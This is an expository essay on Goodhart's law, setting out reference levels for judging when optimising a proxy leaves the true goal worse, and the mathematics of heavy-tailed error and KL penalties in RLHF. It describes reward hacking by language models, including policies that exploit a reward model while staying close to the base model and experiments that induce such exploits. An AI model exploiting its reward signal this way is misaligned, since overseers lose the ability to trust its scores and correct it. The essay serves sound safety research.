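# When optimising a proxy makes the true goal worse, and whether formal tools can detect it

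## What does it mean to say that optimising a proxy makes the true goal worse?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something people value but cannot easily measure. Schools track test scores as a proxy for education, governments track GDP as a proxy for welfare, and AI companies train their systems on a numerical reward that stands in for what users want. Proxies make decisions possible, and optimising them mildly often does good. Optimising them hard can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. The proxy may improve while the thing people value stays roughly where it was, so the effort is wasted, or the thing they value may end up worse than if nobody had optimised the proxy at all. Telling the two apart takes some mathematics, but first we have to decide what "worse" is compared with, and researchers have used more than half a dozen different comparisons.

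Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of an academic department that sets out to maximise its publication count. The department wants research success, but it counts papers because that is easier than judging research. At first the policy helps. But staff have limited hours, and the count doesn't measure a paper's significance or originality, so time spent on either starts to seem wasted. Before long the staff are flooding journals with variations on the same paper, and research success begins to fall while the count keeps rising.

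The *true utility*, V, is research success. The *proxy*, U, is the publication count, rescaled to the same units as V, and the *error*, X = U − V, is the gap between them. The *reference policy* is the distribution of outcomes that the department's way of working produced before anyone announced the rule. *Optimisation pressure* is how far the rule has pushed outcomes towards high U. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, model it as a threshold c, where only states with U ≥ c are allowed and raising c raises the pressure. Machine learning researchers more often report how far the new behaviour has diverged from the reference policy, or how long training has run.

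A department is *overoptimising* when it keeps raising U past the point where V peaks, so that V falls. V may still be higher than when the department adopted the rule. *Pessimisation* is the stronger claim that V has ended below some starting level, and it is meaningless unless that level is specified.

All of this assumes a definite V. The essay *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* disputes that, arguing that people do not have a finished set of values, and that anyone who extracts values from them has to make choices, such as what to do when a person says different things at different times. That seems right, though it weakens some claims more than others. Saying that an outcome falls short of the best requires knowing only which outcomes are best, while saying that it is worse than the start requires a ranking. Only claims about how much worse it is need V to behave like a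 temperature scale, where the zero and the size of a degree are arbitrary but ratios of differences are not. Neth proves matching results for two conditions under which a proxy fails. The condition for missing the best outcome survives any change to V that keeps the best outcomes best, and the condition for falling below the start survives any change that keeps the ranking.

### Goodhart's law

The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, starts its discussion of the subject from this line. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart's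 sentence describes the collapse of a correlation, here the one between the proxy U and the true goal V, and V itself can rise, stay the same or fall as that correlation breaks down.

Manheim and Garrabrant similarly define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants.

- *Regressional.* Selecting for high U also selects for high X. If U is V plus normally distributed noise, a department that hires whoever has the longest publication list gets somebody who is probably good and probably also lucky, so the new colleague will tend to fall short of what the list promised while still beating a random applicant.
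- *Extremal.* Selection pushes outcomes into a region where the old relationship does not hold. Among people who publish two to six papers a year the count may track quality quite well, and somebody who publishes forty is doing something else.
- *Causal.* The person using the proxy intervenes on the system and so breaks the link that made U informative. A teacher who alters the grades raises the metric and teaches nobody anything.
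- *Adversarial.* Other agents with goals of their own respond to the metric. In a story about colonial India which Manheim and Garrabrant treat with some caution, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, argues that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful and that Goodhart's original remark does not seem to have been about the regressional effect. In regressional Goodhart, the result falls short of what U suggested, but nobody in the hiring example is harmed by this. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, it is also the only variant that no imperfect proxy can avoid, so anyone who takes "Goodhart's law applies" to mean "expect damage" will predict damage wherever an imperfect proxy is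 used.

The variants sort failures by mechanism, which does not determine how far V falls. In the cobra story, V ends below its starting point. A teacher who drills general test-taking skill weakens the correlation between two tests, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this need not leave pupils worse off than no drilling would have. It may only mean that more drilling does less good than some. *Embedded Agency* gives a reason to fear the extremal variant most, which is that behaviour changes sharply as pressure grows, so experience at low pressure is a poor guide. That reason does not specify what the behaviour changes from or to.

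### Worse than what?

Theorists usually start by comparing a policy with the best achievable outcome. A policy's *regret* is the difference between the V it obtains and the V that could be obtained by an agent that knows exactly how the world works and what people value. Reinforcement learning theory, which studies agents that learn from reward, relies largely on regret. But a policy can have enormous regret and still do a great deal of good. For example, a department that won one Nobel prize when it could have won three has done badly by this standard.

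A more modest comparison is with the true goal's value when optimisation begins. Most people mean this when they say that a target "made things worse".

The value of freezing the world in its current state differs from the value with no agent deployed, because the world keeps changing without the agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call the value with no agent the *baseline value* and calculate it for a toy world, a 48 by 48 grid whose edges wrap around. One hidden square, the "seek" square, gives reward to anything near it, and a second hidden square gives a penalty. Past human effort has already brought the state close to the seek square. As that effort continues, the state moves one square nearer at each step with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put. Freezing the state would yield a total discounted reward of about 4.1. Continued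 human effort without an agent adds about 3.7, for a baseline value of about 7.8. An agent that achieved a value of 6 would therefore do better than the frozen world but still do harm, because people would have achieved about 7.8 without it.

The no-agent level can also be below the starting level. If a department is losing its best people every year, a rule that slows the decline does good even though V keeps falling. Before-and-after comparisons are misleading in both cases.

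The next level down is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, which Marklund and colleagues call the *orthogonal value*. The world's present state is full of information about human preferences, because people have long arranged it to suit themselves and still do, and because they evolved to like some of what was already there, such as oxygen. The orthogonal value is what remains when all of that information is removed. In the grid it is exactly zero, since a state chosen without reference to the two hidden squares is as likely to be near one as near the other.

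Several theorists set the bottom of their scale at the worst that a capable and malicious agent could do. Marklund and colleagues object that malice is not what most people in AI alignment worry about. They compare what these people do worry about to loggers clearing a rainforest for timber, who harm the animals without meaning to. This is a catastrophe for the animals, but much better for them than deliberate torture. On a scale with deliberate torture at the bottom, the cleared forest falls somewhere in the middle and does not look so bad.

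### A definition of catastrophe

Falling below baseline value is enough to make an agent's performance detrimental, on Marklund and colleagues' account. It is not enough for a catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase has pushed V below the baseline, and nobody should lose sleep over it. So the definition needs a notion of degree, and they get one by measuring how far performance has slid from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

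V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

At η = 0, the condition is that V does not exceed the baseline. At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that distinguished the world from an arbitrary one. The vase example has a very small η. The formula makes sense only where the baseline value exceeds the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this to hold in realistic cases, though they can construct exceptions, such as a grid in which human effort drives the state towards the penalty.

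"Unrelated to human preferences" is hard to define precisely. They define it as a random sequence of states that is statistically independent of what people value and has the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one described by the shortest computer program. In the grid, the simplicity requirement makes no difference, because every independent sequence has the same expected value. It does make a difference in their example from Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. Suppose the game world has a thousand cells along each side and 440 kinds of block, and a human player has spent a long time building a city. A program that picks every state of this world with equal probability needs about twelve symbols of Python, apart from boilerplate. Almost every state it picks is rubble, so the city is destroyed. Another very short program destroys the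 city by filling the entire world with air.

Marklund and colleagues think it very unlikely that any other program of twelve symbols or fewer could produce a nice city, because the program would have to describe the parks and buildings, and that description is long. Their imaginary designer has a phobia of spiders and would prefer no city at all to one built of giant spider-shaped towers, but a program that short cannot describe those towers either. The orthogonal value is therefore that of a ruin, well below the value of the living city and well above that of the spider city.

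The paper presents this argument as informal, and it depends on the choice of programming language. In a language constructed so that the ideal city has the shortest program, the orthogonal value is very high. The paper dismisses such languages as pathological, but leaves open why states with very short programs in ordinary languages should so rarely be desirable. Nobody has calculated an orthogonal value for anything like the real world, so for now η can be used to state theorems but can't be measured in a deployed system.

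V in the formula is an expectation over everything the designer is unsure of before deployment, including which precise description of their own preferences is correct. The definition therefore applies to a way of designing agents, not to a single run. Suppose the baseline is 50 and the orthogonal value is 0, and a design process produces agents that achieve 90 nine times in ten and 0 the tenth time. Its expected performance is 81, which is above the baseline, so the process is not catastrophic to any degree, even though one deployment in ten loses all the value. Identifying that risk requires looking at the distribution of outcomes as well as its mean.

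### Other yardsticks

Part of the case for the new levels is that the older ones, which Marklund and colleagues review, were chosen for other purposes. Fluri and colleagues (2025) measure the shortfall from the best case as a fraction of the distance between best and worst. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) plot performance relative to a world with no optimisation, which is close to baseline value, and their work is about proxies that end up doing harm. Researchers who try to stop agents from causing side effects also use an inaction baseline, but they penalise departures from it to shape the agent's behaviour rather than using it to grade the result. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy proposed comparing an agent with one that always hands the decision back to a human.

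Game-playing research often uses an agent that presses buttons at random as its zero point. Where random actions change little, as in Minecraft, this agent's value is slightly below the baseline value. Where a few random actions could set off something terrible, it would be much lower, perhaps near the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues reject this zero point because a reference level that varies with the environment cannot serve as either anchor. They also abandoned their own idea of using the value obtained by a maximally competent agent pursuing some goal unrelated to human preferences. They thought the result would probably be a disaster, but that a definition should not rest on a guess about what such an agent would do.

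The definition in Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) is the closest to how engineers train language models. An agent hacks a proxy if it does better than a chosen reference policy on the proxy U but worse on the true goal V. Any policy can serve as the reference, which makes the definition convenient but also weakens it. If the reference is already good, an agent that does worse on V may still leave the world better off than having no agent would. And because there is only one reference level, the definition does not distinguish between falling slightly below it and falling far below it.

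Cross and colleagues (2026) define partial catastrophes without reference levels, calling performance ν-catastrophic whenever it is at most a number ν. They use the unqualified term "catastrophe" only for the worst case.

### Two losses and one set of numbers

Neth uses two of the levels as baselines for measuring loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest achievable V minus the V that results from maximising the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the V of the status quo minus the V that results from maximising the proxy. The ideal loss is never smaller than the actual loss, because the V of the status quo cannot exceed the highest achievable V.

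The ideal loss and the actual loss are useful for different decisions. Suppose that finding out what one really values, and maximising that instead of a proxy, takes time and money worth c. Doing so is at least as good as maximising the proxy exactly when c is no greater than the ideal loss. The actual loss determines whether to maximise the proxy at all, if the alternative is to leave things alone.

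An example from the same paper has the two losses pulling apart. Somebody values happiness x and beauty y equally, so V = x + y, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither quantity below zero. The best attainable point has x and y both at about 3.32, for a V of about 6.64. Now let the proxy be happiness alone. Maximising it drives x to about 4.25 and y to zero, and V comes to 4.25. The ideal loss is therefore about 2.4 wherever one begins. Starting from x = y = 3, where V is 6, the actual loss is 1.75. Starting from x = y = 2, where V is 4, the actual loss is −0.25, which is a small gain. The same proxy, pushed to the same extreme, pessimises in one case and improves matters in the other. (Neth argues that real starting points often resemble the first case, with enough balance among the things people value to make a one-sided outcome a step down.)

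Invented numbers for the department illustrate the full set of levels. V is total research success over the next ten years, and the starting level is the value of V if the department stays exactly as it is today. The publication rule first raises V to 60, then brings it back down to 45 as pressure grows.

| Level | Invented V | An outcome of 45 is |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 100 | 55 below |
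| No publication rule (baseline value) | 50 | 5 below |
| Today's department, frozen | 40 | 5 above |
| Unrelated to what anyone wants (orthogonal value) | 0 | 45 above |
| Deliberate sabotage | −100 | 145 above |

Three verdicts on the department are all correct. It has overoptimised, since it fell 15 points from its peak. Its ideal loss is 55 and its actual loss is −5, so the rule has helped by Neth's second measure. The rule has done harm by the standard of Marklund and colleagues, because the department would have reached 50 without it. The degree of catastrophe is 5/50, or 0.1.

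Suppose the pressure continues and V falls to 10. The actual loss is then 30 and the degree of catastrophe is 0.8, so most of what made the department worth having has gone. As a fraction of the distance from best to worst, the shortfall is only 90/200, or 0.45, which sounds survivable, compared with 0.25 if the rule had never been introduced. Neither fraction shows where harm begins.

Multiplying every number in the table by ten and adding seven leaves the degree of catastrophe at 0.8 but raises the actual loss from 30 to 300. When V is fixed only up to such rescaling, the sign of a loss is meaningful, as is its size relative to a cost in the same units, but its size alone is not.

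### Is ending where one began a catastrophe?

People disagreed about this point in the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 blog post. The post models optimisation as selecting outcomes whose U exceeds a threshold, with an error X that is independent of V. It finds that if the error has a heavy enough tail, the expected V returns to its average before selection as the threshold rises without limit, a result it calls catastrophic Goodhart.

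One reader liked the mathematics but objected to the adjective, because ending up as badly off as if one had never optimised is just returning to the start. The reader could also imagine an AI company taking the theorem as reassurance that the worst case is no harm, and pressing ahead. People fear that the optimiser will take the resources they live on for some other purpose. The reader guessed that the same techniques could identify the cases where optimising the proxy U lowers the true goal V.

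The authors replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model that loses one skill completely while learning another. Such a model does about as well as chance on the old task. They had not studied outcomes below the starting average because their assumptions rule them out. Such outcomes require some dependence between error and value, and the authors had not found a simple enough assumption that would produce them. They also thought the extremal variant was more important overall, though they had not set out to model it.

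Then they questioned whether the starting average is harmless. The reader was picturing a random policy as an agent too incompetent to do much damage, in a world where everyone else gets on with life. If the starting point is instead a language model not yet trained to be helpful, then no improvement over it means the alignment work achieved nothing, which is a bad result for the company. And if the system is a superintelligence able to bring about almost anything, a random draw from what it might do could put the world irreversibly into a random state, which would be a global catastrophe.

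The two sides disagree about how high the same average is because the reader is thinking of random *actions*, while the paper's last example is about random *states*. These are very different in Marklund and colleagues' Minecraft world, where a player who presses buttons at random leaves the city almost untouched, but a random arrangement of blocks contains no city. With the department's numbers, the theorem's end point could be just under 50 or close to 0, depending on the starting distribution, which the person applying the theorem has to supply. The reader is right about the result as stated, and the paper is right that "no worse than the reference policy" is reassuring only to the extent that the reference policy is good. Whether a very capable system's outputs before alignment training look more like random button-pressing or scrambled blocks is an empirical question about that system.

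A later paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, uses the word for policies that obtain arbitrarily high reward but no more true utility than the base model (the model before training on the reward). An exercise at the end of the original post shows the limit of this kind of failure. If error and value are independent, an optimised plan is never worse in expectation than a random one, but without independence it can be worse, even when the evaluator is unbiased.

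## Can a proxy whose error is unrelated to value do harm?

Optimising a proxy whose error is independent of V can achieve nothing, but it cannot do harm on average as long as it only chooses among outcomes that the reference policy could already have produced. The same techniques can also help find the harmful cases, because a single covariance determines both whether optimisation is wasted and whether it does harm.

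### The exact condition

Suppose somebody draws outcomes from the reference policy and keeps only those with U ≥ t. Write 1[U ≥ t] for a quantity that equals 1 when an outcome passes and 0 when it fails. By the definition of covariance,

Cov(V, 1[U ≥ t]) = E[V · 1[U ≥ t]] − E[V] · P(U ≥ t),

and dividing through by P(U ≥ t) gives

E[V | U ≥ t] − E[V] = Cov(V, 1[U ≥ t]) / P(U ≥ t).

This standard identity implies that selection lowers the average V below its starting value exactly when the covariance between V and passing the test is negative. If V averages 50 overall and 45 among the tenth of outcomes that pass, the covariance is −0.5, and dividing it by 0.1 gives a change of −5 points.

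AI companies training language models usually apply pressure more smoothly. They maximise average U minus a penalty on the *KL divergence* from the reference policy, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes each output. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, set out, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(U/λ), where λ is the weight on the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Writing β for 1/λ, mean V under the reweighted policy is E[V·exp(βU)] / E[exp(βU)], and differentiating that ratio gives

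d/dβ E_β[V] = Cov_β(U, V),

where the subscript means that the averages are taken under the reweighted policy. This is also a standard identity, and it holds wherever the averages are finite.

The covariance in the threshold formula measures V relative to its starting value, while Cov_β(U, V) measures its slope. A negative slope means overoptimisation, but V falls below its starting value only when the accumulated losses exceed the earlier gains.

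### Why independent error cannot pessimise

Suppose X and V are independent. An outcome with true utility v passes the threshold when X ≥ t − v, so its chance of passing is

g(v) = P(X ≥ t − v).

As v rises the bar for X drops, so g never falls. A quantity cannot covary negatively with a function of itself that never falls. To see this, draw V and V′ independently from the same distribution. Then

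2 · Cov(V, g(V)) = E[(V − V′)(g(V) − g(V′))],

and the two brackets never have opposite signs, so the right-hand side cannot be negative. Mean V after selection is therefore at least mean V before it, at every threshold and for every distribution of X, however wild, provided V has a finite mean.

The same argument covers any method that reweights outcomes by a factor that never falls as U rises. One such method is *best-of-n*, in which a system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest U. The guarantee extends beyond the average to the chance of V landing below any given level, which cannot increase. This is because selection multiplies the density of V at each v by something proportional to g(v), which moves probability towards higher values. A disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance under the reference policy has at most that chance after selection.

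The result is stronger for exponential reweighting. Because exp(βU) = exp(βX) · exp(βV), X and V stay independent after the reweighting, and Cov_β(U, V) reduces to the variance of V. A variance can't be negative, so the average of V never falls as β increases, even from a peak, as long as the averages exist.

This floor does not apply to an optimiser that finds outcomes to which the reference policy gives no probability, since reweighting cannot produce them. Where it does apply, it narrows the search for harm considerably, because pessimisation requires that low-value outcomes are more likely to pass than high-value ones over at least part of the range, and independent error never causes this.

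### How the tails decide what is gained

The floor still allows any gain in V, from none to unlimited. How much V gains depends mostly on the tail of X, meaning how quickly the probability of very large errors falls. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

If X and V both have densities proportional to exp(−|x|^c), the most probable way for them to add up to a large t depends on c. With c = 2, the bell curve, and t = 6, an even split of 3 and 3 gives an exponent of −18, while getting all 6 from one of them gives −36. The even split is about 66 million times as likely. With c = 1/2 and t = 16, an even split gives −5.7 and a single large value gives −4, so the single large value is about five times as likely. When c is above 1, the contours of equal probability bulge outwards, and a line of constant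 X + V touches them in the middle, where the split is even. When c is below 1, the contours curve inwards, and the line touches them at the ends, where one variable supplies the whole total.

When the tails are heavy, therefore, a very high U almost always comes from an enormous X or an enormous V, and hardly ever from moderately large values of both. The enormous value comes from whichever quantity has the heavier tail.

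For example, suppose V is standard normal, so its mean starts at zero, and the error is independent of V with variance 3. We compare a normal error with one that follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail probability falls off like 1/x³.

| Outcomes kept, by U | Mean V, normal error | Mean V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
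| Top 1% | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| Top one in a million | 2.47 | 0.03 |

When the error is normal, V is on average a quarter of U. The top 1% by U have a mean U of 5.3 and a mean V of 1.33. The gap between the two widens as selection gets stricter, but mean V keeps rising. When the error is heavy-tailed, mean V rises, peaks and then falls back towards zero without crossing it. At the top 10%, mean V is slightly higher with heavy-tailed error than with normal error, so a test of only mild selection would give no warning of the later fall.

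A short formula lies behind the table. For a standard normal V, integration by parts gives E[V·g(V)] = E[g′(V)], and from this

E[V | U ≥ t] = (density of U at t) / P(U ≥ t).

Actuaries call the right-hand side a hazard rate. For lifespans, it measures how likely someone who has reached age t is to die immediately afterwards. Both the hazard rate and the gain in V from extreme selection grow without limit for a normal distribution, stay constant for an exponential distribution, and fall to zero for a power law.

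Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove the general versions in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Their proof that V's mean returns to its starting value as t grows assumes that X and V are independent and that V has a finite mean. It also assumes that X is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. This means that when two independent draws of X have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Power laws, log-normal distributions and distributions with tails like exp(−x^a), with a between 0 and 1, are all subexponential. Finally, V's tail must be lighter than X's by more than a factor of t, in the sense that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

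The proof divides up the possible values of V. For moderate v, the tail of X is so flat that P(X > t − v) is almost the same as P(X > t), so passing the test barely changes the shape of V's distribution. Cases where X and V both contribute much of the total are rare because X is subexponential, and cases where V supplies nearly all of it are rare because V's tail is lighter. Very negative values of V were already unlikely and become more likely only if X can compensate, which it seldom does. V's average among the cases that pass is therefore close to its original average. If V has the much heavier tail instead, X returns to its own average and V accounts for all the gains.

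For the optimistic result, they assume that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, which requires tails lighter than any exponential. Then V grows without limit if it has a finite mean and no upper bound. The proof is short. Choose any level c and let p be the probability that V exceeds c + 1. Among outcomes that pass, the odds of V being below c, against its being above c + 1, are at most

(1/p) · P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1),

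and by assumption this goes to zero. So V ends up above c almost every time, and c could have been anything.

These results hold in the limit, and the paper's simulations give some idea of how soon they matter. The simulated optimiser drew up to 65,536 samples, kept the one with the highest U, and repeated this 100 times for each pair of distributions. Where the standard deviations were defined, V's was twice X's, so most of the ordinary variation in U was real value. With normal error, V kept rising as the number of samples grew. With log-normal or Student's t error, V rose and then fell. The peak came between a hundred and a thousand samples in five of the six cases, and close to the largest number tried in the sixth. With error from the Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, V never rose noticeably above zero.

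### Weak and strong laws

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum but measure the correlation between U and V among the outcomes in the top fraction α by U. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when this correlation goes to zero as α shrinks, and *strong* when it turns negative, which they describe as the case where further optimisation harms the goal.

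The harm is a fall in V from the peak it reaches during optimisation. In the paper's main example of the strong law, V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. V first rises, then drops sharply, and according to the paper ends at the value it would have had with no optimisation.

A closely related case can be solved exactly. Let the error be at least 0.1, with P(X > x) = (0.1/x)³ above that. For any threshold t of at least 1.1, integrating over V gives

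E[V | U ≥ t] = t / (2t − 1).

The mean of V starts at 0.5. It is 0.92 among the roughly 5% of outcomes that pass t = 1.1, 0.67 among the roughly one in 2,700 that pass t = 2, and 0.52 among the roughly one in a million that pass t = 11. It stays above 0.5 however large t becomes, as the floor requires. Under the strong law with independent error, the mean therefore falls from its peak (overoptimisation) but never below its starting value (pessimisation).

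The correlation can also give a false alarm. When V and X are both normal, it falls very slowly towards zero while V grows without limit. The mismatch is worse when both follow power laws, because the correlation can then be negative while V goes to infinity. Suppose the density of V falls off like v^(−γ) and that of X like x^(−β), with γ larger than β, so that the error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation among top outcomes is then negative, and conclude that optimising U would be greatly counter-productive. But a few of these outcomes pass because V alone is about as large as t. Their share of the total shrinks like t^(−(γ−β)), and each contributes about t, so together they add a term of order t^(1−(γ−β)) to mean V. If γ − β is 1/2, that term grows like the square root of t, even though the "strong" law holds. Mean V returns to its starting value only when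 the exponents differ by more than 1, which is why *Catastrophic Goodhart* requires V's tail to be lighter by more than a factor of t.

The decline can also come very late. In a power-law example with γ = 7, β = 3.5 and an error whose standard deviation is 1/256 that of V, El-Mhamdi and Hoang see the strong effect only when selection reaches about one outcome in four million. With a uniform V and log-normal error, their numerical calculations suggest that V rises, falls and then rises again to a higher peak, though they caution that these calculations may be unreliable. Even if V does rise again, it must eventually return to one half, because log-normal error is subexponential and a bounded V satisfies the tail condition.

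The paper's simulation of a recommender system drops the independence assumption. A user's tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown them, and the proxy underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, U and V had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest U, 61,099, had a V of only 986, while the best available V was 56,539. To call this pessimisation, one would need to compare 986 with the average candidate's V. The same paper has a theorem in which V goes to minus infinity, but it requires the tail of the error to get heavier as V gets worse.

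### What a KL penalty does about it

Companies commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They fit a reward model to people's judgements of sample responses, then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model's score is U, and the penalty on KL divergence is meant to keep the language model's output close to text that the reward model scores reliably.

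*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that this protection can fail completely when reward is heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, and any target, however high, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds the target and whose KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily small. The construction raises the total probability of outcomes with reward above some very high t to c/t. Since each of these outcomes is worth more than t, the mean rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

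For example, suppose the reward X under the old policy has P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1. A new policy copies the old one 999 times in a thousand and otherwise picks an outcome worth more than 10,000, which the old policy would do once in a trillion draws. The mean reward rises from 1.5 to about 16.5, and the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If the reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, 0.02 nats would allow an increase of less than 0.2. If the new policy instead picks outcomes above a million, once in 100,000 draws, the gain is the same and the KL divergence is less than a fiftieth as large.

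The rest of the proof extends this result from distributions of reward to language models. It assumes that adding a given word fragment (a *token*) to a text always produces the same new text, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Under those conditions, policies can achieve arbitrarily high average reward while their token-by-token choices stay arbitrarily close to the base model's.

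Such a policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time, so if V is light-tailed, its mean can barely exceed the base model's. This part of the argument does not require independence. It rules out gains more firmly than losses, because the paper's definition of a light tail covers only large positive values. If V's *negative* tail is heavy, the same construction in reverse can lower mean V by any amount with almost no KL divergence. If V is bounded between 0 and 100, however, a policy that departs from the base model once in a thousand responses can change mean V by at most 0.1 in either direction.

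The theorem proves that bad policies with excellent scores exist, but not that training finds them. The paper suggests it is more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow large during training, in which case V might grow too. It predicts problems if engineers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as some do. Training can then change three things about the policy: the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. Once exploits account for most of the reward, lowering the quality of ordinary responses reduces the reward only slightly, and the freed divergence can go towards more extreme exploits. This argument about incentives is plausible, but the paper does not prove it.

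A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the blog post presenting these results, doubted that the exploits would go unnoticed, because a few responses that earn enough reward to reshape the policy should stand out as outliers in the training data. The post had said it was impossible to distinguish such a policy from the base model by watching its actions, and in reply the wording was changed to "difficult". The remaining concern was that future training methods might hide the reward distribution from people, or that systems might work out an exploit without having tried it in training. The commenter's argument seems stronger for present methods.

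If the error is light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper bound, the paper finds that V goes to infinity as the penalty is relaxed. The printed proof is hard to follow, but the result follows directly from the slope formula if the tails are lighter than every exponential. Exponential reweighting then affects V exactly as it would if U were a perfect measure, and increasing β concentrates probability on ever higher values of V. If the error is heavy-tailed, E[exp(βX)] is infinite for every positive β, so there is no best policy.

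In two sets of experiments, researchers produced the failure on purpose. Kwa and his co-authors trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with a reward model's score standing in for V and a heavy-tailed bonus for the number of times the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty automatically to hold the KL divergence near a target and did not clip the rewards. Midway through training, the model wrote readable text with too many "the"s. Later it wrote almost nothing else, and U passed a billion. The paper shows sample texts but no curve of V, though a page of "the" is surely worse than what the base model wrote. If so, V fell below the base model's level. This was possible because the bonus was not independent of quality, since no good text consists mostly of one word.

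Zhang and colleagues made the reward heavy-tailed without changing how it ranked responses. They raised the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping its sign, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the result. They used a larger reward model, which played no part in training, to estimate V. Under a KL penalty, this estimate rose and then collapsed. Under a Rényi penalty, a relative of the chi-squared divergence that penalises making rare outcomes common much more heavily, it rose and levelled off. They describe a collapse from a peak, which leaves open whether V ended below its starting level.

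### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Nobody can measure X directly without knowing V, so *Catastrophic Goodhart* measures the tail of U. A light-tailed U suggests a light-tailed X, because if X were heavy-tailed, V would have to cancel its extremes to keep their sum light-tailed. The paper examines two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, using each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. It also uses Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat. This second test is closer to training, where a competent model supplies the text.

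The small model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on the texts by Llama. Starling's scores on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and one outlier suggested they might be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The Hill estimator, which uses the largest observations to estimate how fast a tail decays, was inconclusive.

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the paper also reports an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence had a reward of about 2.2, and Llama would have produced it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that used this sequence one time in a hundred would gain about 0.03 in average reward for a KL divergence of 13 nats, far less than it could gain at the same divergence by selecting good ordinary responses. The search therefore did not find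 the exploits that the theorem requires, which combine extreme reward with little KL divergence. However, it covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10^2000 sequences, and a stronger search might find better exploits.

There is some evidence that optimisation can make the upper tail of a proxy's rewards heavier. Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they also trained a model to attack a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model by searching for meaningless token patterns. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model first rose and then fell. A tail estimate based on ordinary text can therefore become inaccurate once an optimiser has searched for exploits. Estimates also differ between prompts, so *Best-of-Tails* (2026) measures the tail separately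 for each prompt before deciding how cautiously to select.

Clipping or squashing the reward makes it light-tailed and prevents unbounded exploits, but it can introduce a new error where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, and a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to ruin.

Rescaling U without changing the order of its values also has no effect on methods that use only its ranking. Best-of-n picks the same answer whether the scores are U, the logarithm of U or the tenth power of U, although these can have very different tails. This is consistent with the theorems because they assume that the error X is independent of V on one particular scale, and stretching U destroys that independence. A histogram of rewards therefore cannot show how best-of-n will affect V unless one also knows how the error relates to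 V.

Experiments suggest that the relationship between the error and V matters more than the error's tails. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising against small reward models lowers V after a point. Light-tailed error that is independent of V should let V keep rising, and the reward models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* look light-tailed. That paper's preferred explanation is that the errors depend on V, perhaps because the responses that a reward model overrates most have features people dislike. Light tails do not prevent harm in that case. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that with normally distributed scores, best-of-n can improve and then deteriorate if right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore examines how an answer's rank by U relates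 to its true utility. Its measure stays the same if U is rescaled in any way that preserves the order, and it requires a sample of answers whose V has been established.

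## How can a proxy that tracks value at first turn against it?

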